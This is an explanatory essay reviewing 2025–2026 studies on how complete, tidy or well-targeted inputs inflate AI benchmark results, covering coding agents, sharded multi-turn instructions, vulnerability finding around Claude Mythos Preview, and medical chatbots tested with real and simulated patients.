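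Steps to reproduce seem to help little, whether or not the request also states the desired behaviour. This is surprising, since a human programmer would usually want them. The desired behaviour was still in the request when the researchers took the steps out, and it might have made up for their absence. The paper's other comparisons include requests without it. In those, DeepSeek V4 Pro fixed 48.1% of the bugs when it got only the problem and, by subtraction, about 47.9% when it also got the steps. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash are 45.3% and 47.6%. The steps may add little because an agent can run the code and trigger the bug itself, though some individual bugs may still need them.

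Style mattered even less. When the researchers changed only the wording and kept all the information, success on bug fixes didn't change on average. Success on feature requests fell by 1.8 points, and no single model showed a statistically significant difference.

Some of the 8-point fall for desired behaviour may come from unfair grading. Tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which make up at least 45% of the 381 tasks, come with a separate list of requirements stating the behaviour that the hidden tests check. The researchers merged this list into the request before sorting it, so removing the desired behaviour from a bug report probably removed many of those requirements too. An agent that chose a different but sensible behaviour would then fail, much as in the scikit-learn example. But for the user, a wrong guess about what they wanted is still a failure. To tell how much of the fall is real, someone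 would have to ask users whether they would accept the failed fixes.

The same point may explain why feature requests suffered less. Anyone requesting a feature has to say what it should do, so even the shortest version of the request includes the desired behaviour.

The choice of tasks could bias the result in either direction. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the 381 chosen tasks and 63.0% of those left out, so the chosen tasks were harder. Their original requests were also unusually complete, so there was more to remove than in a typical benchmark problem.

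Another limit is that a model wrote the realistic versions. Human annotators checked 100 rewritten requests and found almost no loss of information, but a developer might have phrased the requests differently or left out different things. A developer in a hurry, for example, might drop the error message and keep the desired behaviour.

The test also uses only the opening message of each session and doesn't let the agent ask questions. In the Sphinx case, an agent could settle the matter by asking whether MySQL and mysql are supposed to be different terms. An agent that asks good questions might recover most of the 8 points, so the test probably overstates the loss for developers who are available to answer.

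The researchers didn't test GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3, which they name as leading systems, or anything released since. Stronger models may be better at guessing what a developer wants, but there is little sign of this among the seven models tested. Each lost between 10% and 16% of its original score, and the best lost about 15%.

### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

The casual requests in *RealSWE* were still fairly clean, because GPT-5.4 wasn't told to include spelling mistakes or broken formatting. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such flaws in medicine. They took 208 patient cases, 147 of them from a Reddit forum, and altered the text in nine ways that should not affect the medical advice, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces, putting everything in lower case, or making the language more dramatic.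 Four models then answered the patients, and the researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or use other medical resources.

Models often give different answers to the same message, so the researchers first measured how often the advice changed when they repeated it. Compared with this baseline, the share of cases in which the advice about managing at home changed was 7.0 percentage points higher with typing errors, 6.4 with extra spaces and 12.9 with dramatic language. Dangerous changes, in which models wrongly switched to advising self-care, rose by 5.9 points with dramatic language, 4.6 with lower case and 1.8 with typing errors. Overall accuracy did not change, so the alterations must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show the harm to patients who needed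 care.

In a second experiment, with 1,333 cases mostly from medical exam questions, the models' diagnoses did get less accurate. When the models read a written description of the case, accuracy fell by 7.0 points with typing errors, 8.7 with extra spaces and 7.7 with lower case. Swapping the patient's gender, in cases where gender shouldn't matter, lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. The drops are oddly similar for such different alterations, and something common to all the altered runs may have contributed.

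These results are weak evidence about current models. The study tested GPT-4, Palmyra-Med and two versions of Llama 3, and the smaller Llama also rewrote some of the messages and labelled the advice. Still, a hospital couldn't safely assume from the coding results that untidy text is harmless, because coding agents can check a guess by running the program, while a model that answers a patient in one go has no such check.

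Doctors are also sensitive to presentation. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared clinicians with models on cases presented as summaries or as conversations, and the clinicians changed their recommendations about 20% more than the models did. So a model whose recommendations change with the format may be no worse than the doctor it would assist. The choice of model probably matters more than how the case is written. When *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) removed gender from patient cases, physicians averaged 83.5% accuracy and GPT-4o 82.8%, but a DeepSeek model scored only 55.4%. The gap between the two models is several times larger than any fall in accuracy that Gourabathina and colleagues measured.

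### A request spread over several messages

People often start with a vague request and add details as the conversation goes on. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this by cutting complete benchmark instructions into pieces called shards. One instruction is a school maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. The melting can come last, and a model that answers before then will get three hours instead of the correct five.

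The researchers used 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. A simulated user revealed at most one piece of an instruction per message. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when instructions were split up this way than when they were given complete. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths problems and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The scoring was fairly generous, since a conversation ended in success as soon as the model gave a right answer, however many wrong ones came before it.

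The rewording caused little of the drop in scores. In a control condition, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original score. This fits the finding that casual style hardly affects coding agents. It also suggests that an easy remedy is to paste everything into a new conversation once the details are clear.

Cutting an instruction into as many pieces as possible is an extreme test, and the researchers admit that it can look adversarial. They therefore divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces made the results much less reliable.

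Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th). With sharded instructions, the score in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. An evaluator who keeps the best of ten runs would therefore miss most of the loss that users face.

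Laban and colleagues blame the models' tendency to answer too early. A model fills the gaps with assumptions, proposes a full solution, and then builds on it even after later messages have contradicted it. In one experiment, the simulated user repeated every fact in a final message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when given the complete instruction. The earlier conversation evidently lowered the score even when the last message contained everything the model needed.

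Newer models lose less accuracy, but the losses are still large. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the average fall shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models on the same test, with falls of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest fall, so a leaderboard of single-message tests won't show which model copes best with a real conversation.

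The two papers' figures are hard to compare directly, because GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, averaged over the six kinds of task, but 19 in the rerun. Comparing models within the rerun is a safer guide to progress, and there GPT-5.6 Luna lost a little under 6 points less than GPT-4o. Luna still lost about twice the 6.4 points that coding agents lost when given sparse requests, though the tasks are different.

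Li and colleagues also tested how much of the fall in scores comes from a model's own earlier replies, by replaying the conversations with each of those replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, roughly a seventh of the average fall. They rose by 22.3 points where the model had to issue commands to other software, but dropped by 13.3 in coding, where earlier drafts are often useful. A model's early mistakes therefore explain part of the fall, but scattering the facts over several messages seems to lower scores by itself.

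Letting models look facts up doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models with several retrieval methods, and sharded questions produced worse answers on average with every method. This is partly because a sharded question produces a different search query from a complete one, so the search finds different documents.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated user is too passive. It never corrects a wrong assumption, whereas a person who read "three hours" might reply that the snowballs are melting. The criticism seems fair, and real users would probably rescue some of the failed conversations. But the simulated user is also unusually helpful in always supplying every fact eventually, so Laban and colleagues think real losses are larger. Only tests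 with real people can show which effect is stronger.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to understand the user. That is true of the early messages, where guessing may be a sensible way to be helpful, but by the end the model has received every fact and would usually succeed if the same facts were in one message.

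Their remedy is more convincing than this argument. They put a second model between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction, and report that this recovers much of the lost performance. If a product did this for every user, a benchmark of complete requests would be a better guide to its performance, because real requests would be prepared in the same way.

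### Office work with less context

OpenAI has tried a similar change on professional work. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experts from 44 occupations turn their own work into tasks, such as preparing a report from a set of spreadsheets. Reviewers checked each task about five times on average, and the experts revised it between reviews. Other professionals then compared the model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

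In a side experiment, the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average. They left out where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

This supports the coding results with evidence from a very different kind of work, but the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the model. The human expert already knew the context of the job, and a grader may mark down a report for lacking a format nobody asked for. The shortened requests also left out several kinds of help at once, so the experiment can't show how much of GPT-5's original score depended on being told which file to open and where to look.

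## Pointing the model at the right place

An evaluator who tells a model which file to open has done part of the model's job, and in some kinds of work, finding the right file is most of the job. The clearest evidence comes from computer security, where several groups in April 2026 tested models on the same two software flaws but gave them very different amounts of code to read.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do harm. A model that is given a piece of code only has to judge whether it is flawed, whereas finding a vulnerability means picking out the flawed piece from thousands of others without wrongly flagging the rest. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, point out that many security tests leave out a security engineer's first task, deciding which code to examine. A complete medical case description helps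 a model in a similar way, because somebody has already decided which symptoms belong in it.

### What Anthropic reported about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before others had equally capable models. The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. They said thousands were serious, but could describe only a few because over 99% were still unfixed.

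Others used two of these flaws as test cases. One had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. A function copies data from a network message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. The other had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It is much subtler because it causes problems only when several unlikely conditions hold at once.

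Nobody told Mythos where these flaws were. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in a single paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test for possible flaws. But the scaffold divided up the search. It first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. The scaffold then had each agent focus on a different file, starting with the highest-rated, and finally had another copy of the model check the reports and discard the unimportant ones.

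Each agent therefore had a file to concentrate on, but the model had ranked the files without knowing the answer. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues note, nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Someone who gives another model the right piece of code is repeating only that run and skipping the rest of the search.

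### Eight small models and one function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort soon questioned whether this work needed a model like Mythos. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection. He cut the flawed function out of FreeBSD, gave it to eight small or inexpensive models, and told them that it handles login data from the network and that the sender controls the length of that data. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

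The OpenBSD function was harder. One of the eight models explained the whole flaw, another explained part of the reasoning behind it, and a third called the code robust. Fort says his prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number wraps around, which is central to this flaw.

The test shows that cheap models can recognise a fairly simple flaw when someone shows it to them and mentions the relevant fact about the input. Some readers thought it showed more. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described small models hunting the same bugs, although the article explains that Fort supplied the code snippets.

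### From the whole file to the function

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured how much the narrowing helps. The company gave five models first the entire file containing each flaw and then only the flawed function, and ran every test eight times. The table counts the runs, out of eight, in which a model's main finding was in the right function and the model did not go on to call the code safe. For OpenBSD, the model also had to name at least one of the flaw's three components.

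| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Total (of 40) | 1 | 31 | 2 | 35 |

Across both flaws, the models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs when given the whole file and in 66 of 80 when given the function. These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run lists, and its summary totals are slightly lower in places.

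Some of that rise is automatic. A model that sees only one function can hardly report a bug in another, so anything it reports will be in the right place. Complete explanations remained rare. On OpenBSD, only four runs named all three components, and in one of those DeepSeek R1 concluded that the code was safe. On FreeBSD, no run met Semgrep's standard for a full answer.

The whole-file results may also understate what the models can do. In another 18 runs, the model mentioned the right function but put a different problem first. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in seven of its eight FreeBSD runs, and a scaffold that followed up every suspicion might have caught the flaw in those seven.

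Semgrep's conclusion that none of the five models finds either flaw without very revealing hints is probably too strong. According to The Decoder, Vidoc Security ran two of the same models inside an open-source coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Semgrep also says that its whole-file test follows Anthropic's method, but it gave the models the right file from the start. Semgrep's experiment is good evidence that narrowing the input from a file to a function makes the task much easier, but it can't show how hard it is to find the right file in a whole codebase.

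Both firms' conclusions suit their products. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE sells such a system. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model looks at it, and admits that this result was not unwelcome. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because it sells the model. AISLE and Semgrep both published material that lets others check their work. Their experiments also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Fort tested the models only on isolated functions, and Semgrep's models also flagged the FreeBSD function in most runs when given it alone. Only Semgrep tested whether models could flag it when given the whole file.

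### False alarms

After Fort's post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time.

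This makes the original eight out of eight much less impressive, because a program that called everything vulnerable would have got the same score. In Fort's second test, a model was only one and a half times as likely to flag the flawed version as the repaired one. Of the 30 flags, 18 were correct, so a reviewer who began by thinking the two versions equally likely should be only 60% confident that flagged code is flawed.

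The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that a system wrongly flags. It matters far more in a search than in a test on one function, because nearly all the code in a search is harmless. In a hypothetical codebase with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that never misses a flaw but wrongly flags 10% of harmless functions would raise about 1,000 false alarms (9,999 × 0.1) and find one real flaw. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each report, checking them all would take about four weeks of full-time work. To raise only about one false alarm, the model would need a rate of 1 in 10,000. On a test made up only of flawed functions, it would score 100% at either rate.

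Fort's 12 out of 18 would give about 6,700 false alarms in this calculation, but it shouldn't be used here because repaired code is an unusually hard harmless case. It still copies data from a stranger into a small space and differs from the flawed version by little more than one check, whereas most functions contain nothing so suspicious. Fort also suspects that his prompt nudged the models towards finding something. Estimating the general false-alarm rate would require testing the models on a random sample of ordinary functions from the same codebase.

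### AISLE's reply

Fort had said in the original post that these tests measured what a model can do once the relevant code has been isolated, not end-to-end discovery. He called the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He answered the obvious objection by saying that a well-designed system isolates the code itself, as both AISLE's and Anthropic's do. He also treated false alarms as a problem for the system to handle. A model that flags repaired code would overwhelm the software's maintainers, so the system needs further stages that check each report. And because small models are cheap, a firm can run them on everything instead of guessing where to look.

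This is a reasonable defence of a way of building products. Anthropic's own scaffold narrowed the search too, and it would be unfair to deny a small model the same help. But Fort knew which function to cut out because Anthropic had already published the answer. A system without the answer will also pass many harmless functions to the model, and the first experiment didn't test how the models would handle those. If the system scans everything, it doesn't have to choose where to look, but the model then has to assess every harmless function in the codebase.

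In principle, extra checking stages can remove most false alarms. In the invented example, three filters that each remove 90% of them would cut 1,000 to 1. This works only if the filters make different mistakes, and a model that reported a nonexistent flaw the first time may well report it again when asked to check. Filters can also discard real flaws. If each filter keeps a real flaw 90% of the time, the flaw has a 73% chance of passing all three.

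A week later, Fort tried the whole approach in *System Over Model*, using a simple scanner that goes through every file separately. A model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings over several rounds, with the ability to search the rest of the code. When six models scanned the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file this way, they caught the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired version in only 1 of 18.

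Three of the models had also taken the earlier test, which allows a fairer comparison. With the isolated function, they flagged the flawed code in 9 of 9 runs and the repaired code in 4 of 9. With the scanner and the whole file, they flagged the flawed code in 6 of 9 runs and the repaired code in 1 of 9. They therefore missed the flaw more often with the scanner but raised fewer false alarms. Fort counted only false alarms about this flaw, so the figures exclude other mistaken reports on the same file.

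Fort then used the scanner with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, to check all of the about 35,000 files in the kernel, the core of the FreeBSD operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and he examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that seems to be 26 years old.

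This supports Fort's position much better than the first experiment did, because nobody pointed the model at these bugs. The false-alarm rate is still unknown, since he doesn't report how many of the hundreds of findings were wrong. He also doesn't claim that the scanner found the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

An independent rerun gives a better idea of how many false alarms the scanner raises. For clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher ran Fort's scanner on the roughly 50 files in the part of FreeBSD that contains the known flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner reported 30 findings. The researcher checked all of them and found one real defect, which wasn't the known flaw. With GPT-OSS-20B, the scanner flagged the known flaw but dropped it when the review rounds gave conflicting results.

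The misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the flawed file, Gemma found the flaw all 17 times. An added filter, which checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, cut the 30 findings to 5. It also kept the real flaw in all five tests where the researcher supplied that finding separately. This is encouraging, though the filter needs testing on code whose flaws its designer doesn't already know.

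The rerun also raises a doubt about Semgrep's FreeBSD results. Gemma hallucinated a length check in its one failed run, and so reported only a minor rounding problem. Semgrep gave partial credit for a rounding problem in the same function. Some of the successes in its FreeBSD column may therefore come from models that missed the main flaw.

### Tests on whole codebases

Larger studies confirm that eight out of eight was not typical, even for models told where to look. In *HoF-Bench*, AISLE's Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had discovered. For each vulnerability, they named between one and seven files to examine, including the flawed one. The best model found 65 of the 95 over four attempts. The median model found 31% of the 45 flaws in C, the language of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. Simecek and colleagues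 acknowledge that naming the files helps substantially, and that their study doesn't measure false alarms or the ability to search a whole codebase.

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the effect of pointing. It uses 35 codebases with known logic flaws, such as a missing permission check. Agents searched each codebase freely, then repeated the search with a list of functions that a model had ranked by how relevant to security they seemed. An agent got credit for a flaw it found in at least one of three runs. False alarms are reported as the average per run.

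| Agent | Free search: flaws found | Free search: false alarms | With list: flaws found | With list: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 410 | 13 | 1,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 240 | 9 | 598 |

GPT-5.4 found none of the 35 flaws with or without the list. The list helped Opus 4.7 find more than twice as many flaws, but false alarms rose in proportion, staying at about 82 for each flaw found. For Opus 4.8, false alarms per flaw found nearly doubled, from 34 to 66. The list put more of the flaws in front of the agents but didn't make them better at telling flawed code from harmless code.

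The same study offers some support for Fort's claim that a system can do the narrowing. The ranking and some simple filters cut the number of functions to examine by a factor of about 31, and the shortlist still contained all 35 flawed functions. Armillotta and colleagues then had Opus 4.7 examine every function on the shortlist, with added information about the surrounding program. It found 20 of the 35 flaws and wrongly flagged 1,732 functions, about 28% of those it examined but less than 1% of those the system started with. A model had picked the shortlisted functions because they looked sensitive, so the 28% too is probably higher than the rate for ordinary code. Some of the false alarms may also be real flaws that nobody has documented.

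Isolating a function can also make a flaw harder to recognise. When Opus 4.7 saw the shortlisted functions one at a time, with no information about the rest of the program, it found only 9 of the 35 flaws. One of the flawed functions, in a program for managing virtual machines, looks correct line by line but lacks a check that similar functions in the same program have. An evaluator who isolates such a function removes the evidence of the flaw along with the irrelevant code, and the model may score lower than it would with access to the whole program.

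Agents do poorly when they get almost no direction. Priyanshu and colleagues gave 27 models 500 tasks, each with a codebase and a general description of one type of weakness, and asked for the files that contained it. The best was GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting. On average, 31% of the files it named were right, and it named 22% of the files it should have. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a single correct file.

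The models then searched the repaired versions of the same codebases, where the right answer was to report nothing. GPT-5.5 did so only 27.9% of the time. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano did so 86.8% of the time, but it had also found almost nothing in the flawed versions. A benchmark that scored only the flawed or only the repaired versions would favour models that report too much or almost nothing, respectively.

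These agents worked under much tighter limits than Anthropic's did. They could issue only 15 commands per task and couldn't run the program, so the results are a poor guide to what a long and expensive search would find. A repaired codebase may also contain other weaknesses of the same type, in which case some of the reports counted as false alarms were correct.

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, also found that agents were good at writing repairs but struggled to discover the flaws. They used 920 flaws in codebases with a median of 1,811 files. Agents may fail to locate a flaw even when they are given a description of it. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, gave agents the public notice about each vulnerability, and the best combination of model and scaffold located only 7 of the 31 hardest. The marking was strict, since an agent had to come within five lines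 of both the place where an attacker's input enters the program and the place where it does damage.

None of these benchmark results are for Mythos, so the evidence about its false alarms comes mostly from Anthropic and the people who received its reports. Anthropic had concentrated on memory errors, partly because a checking tool can easily confirm them when the program runs. It sent 112 such reports from an earlier model to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues say they don't have this near-perfect check for logic flaws, the kind in the Antaeus study.

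By May 2026, independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the reports that Mythos rated as high or critical severity. They judged 90.6% valid but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Anthropic had already filtered these reports, so the figures measure the performance of the whole system rather than how often the model alone raises a false alarm.

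VulnCheck, a security company, doubts that the share of valid reports is as high as Anthropic says. It found more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones in the project's public ledger. Duplicates can be real flaws that somebody else reported first, so this doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's figure. VulnCheck also cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainer judged one to be real, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms.

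The closest comparison of the two companies' complete systems is a count of published flaws. Fort reports in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that FreeBSD issued eight security notices in April 2026, and that Anthropic and AISLE had each found three of the flaws. Both companies searched a whole codebase without an evaluator directing them to the right place. But three finds each is a small sample, and the count leaves out how many false alarms each company had to sort through. It also can't show that small models were enough, because AISLE uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's.

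## Replacing the person on the other side

Unlike an agent that searches a codebase for a flaw, an AI system that helps patients or customers relies on them to describe the problem. They may leave out a crucial fact or misread a correct reply. Evaluators usually avoid these difficulties by writing down in advance everything the person could have said, or by having a language model play the person.

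### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what this leaves out. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

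The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly and asked them the same questions. The table shows how often each model named at least one condition from a list doctors had written for the scenario.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |

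This drop comes from the input, because the models and scenarios stayed the same and only the messages changed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and got narrow answers. Command R+ had the lowest score with the full scenarios and the highest in conversation, though the conversation scores are too close to rank the models with confidence.

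More information was lost after the models had answered. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained a relevant condition, so roughly half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned one left it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

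Input preparation doesn't explain this second loss, because these people had a right answer on the screen and didn't use it. Fuller messages might have helped indirectly, by letting the models suggest fewer wrong conditions. A test without people still misses this loss, because removing the person who types the question also removes the person who reads the reply. An evaluator who scored only the models' replies would find an average gap of about 26 points between the direct test and the conversations, and measuring what patients end up believing would add at least another 34 points.

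The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, and the two groups chose the right course of action about equally often. A health service that knew only the chatbots' average score of 94.9% on the full scenarios would have expected a large benefit from them, but this study found no benefit.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Across the scenarios, exam scores and human results were largely unrelated.

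Simulated patients did not predict the real participants' results any better. A language model playing the patient read each scenario, consulted the same chatbots and answered the same questions. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the real participants. Its results were also much less varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated patients and the real participants also found relevant conditions in different scenarios.

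The participants were playing patients, which could bias the result either way. They worked from a description written by doctors, whereas a sick person has to notice a symptom and find words for it. But a sick person also has more reason to read the answer carefully than a participant paid £2.25.

The models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best. Newer ones know more medicine, but lack of knowledge can't have been the main problem for models that already scored 94.9% when given the full scenario. Users would probably gain more from a model that asks better questions and gives a clearer answer. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for real users.

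### Making the model ask

Doctors interview patients rather than relying on them to volunteer the right facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the interview were enough to reach the finally accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. An evaluation that gives the model a complete written case leaves out the interview.

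To test the start of a consultation, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that each open with a short, mostly harmless-sounding message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Over the next few messages, the patient in that case mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and strange breathing, which together suggest a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers ran the cases in July 2026 on one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions.

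The models did recognise the danger once they had the facts. When a patient announced an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep despite the diabetic symptoms, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases. Early advice isn't always harmful, and several of these replies also asked sensible questions. But a patient who feels very ill may stop reading after the advice about toast and bananas and miss the questions.

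Hua and colleagues then told the models to ask the most urgent questions before giving any advice. The models stopped giving early advice entirely, but they still didn't reliably ask the right question. In a further set of runs, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when the model asked. Before the patient mentioned the skipped insulin without being asked, the diabetes had come up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In a case about a sore calf, the long car journey that pointed to a blood clot came up in all six conversations. Four cases with one run per model are too few to show how common such failures are, but they show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to ask for the fact it needs to apply that knowledge.

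Hua and colleagues also describe a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. A doctor's complete case description wouldn't normally include such remarks.

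In a much larger test, *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records with 24 fields for clinical facts. Each model diagnosed the same cases under two conditions. In one, it got the whole record. In the other, it got a brief note and could question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Accuracy fell for all 15 models when they had to ask questions, by 13 to 39 percentage points. The best of them, Kimi K2.5, fell from 72.0% to 41.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 63.5% to 24.7%.

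These falls start from a score already lower than an exam result. When Mohamed and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, the models lost 10 to 26 points before any conversation began. The options had included the correct diagnosis among a few wrong ones, and patients don't provide such a list.

Failure to ask explains only part of the drop in accuracy in conversation. The models' questions were nearly all relevant but brought out only 10% to 37% of the information in the record. Models that brought out more weren't noticeably more accurate, and the most accurate, Kimi K2.5, brought out only 14%. Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 failed consultations by three of the models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or recommended general further tests, even when it had enough evidence to commit to an answer.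 Such responses are scored as failures, although some patients might appreciate a doctor who admits uncertainty at a first appointment.

Three resident physicians did better than five models with the same simulated patient, averaging 48% to the models' 27% on 60 difficult cases and needing fewer turns. The comparison somewhat overstates the physicians' advantage, because the five models didn't include Kimi K2.5 and some were already old. The physicians too might have scored higher if they had been given the complete record instead of having to ask for information, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

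Doctors gather information from laboratories and scans as well as from patients. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested whether models could do the same in 20 complex blood-cancer cases. Models had to request each piece of clinical data separately over three rounds, from the first appointment to the long-term treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of the 32 models, at 68.1%. On average, the models obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when they often did not request the genetic results that matter most for choosing a treatment.

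Models that obtained more of the data were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. This may be because stronger models are better at both gathering and interpreting data. The difference from MedRoundsQA, where the amount of information hardly mattered, may also be due to the kind of case. A model can do without much of a general interview by guessing well, but it can't guess the result of a genetic test.

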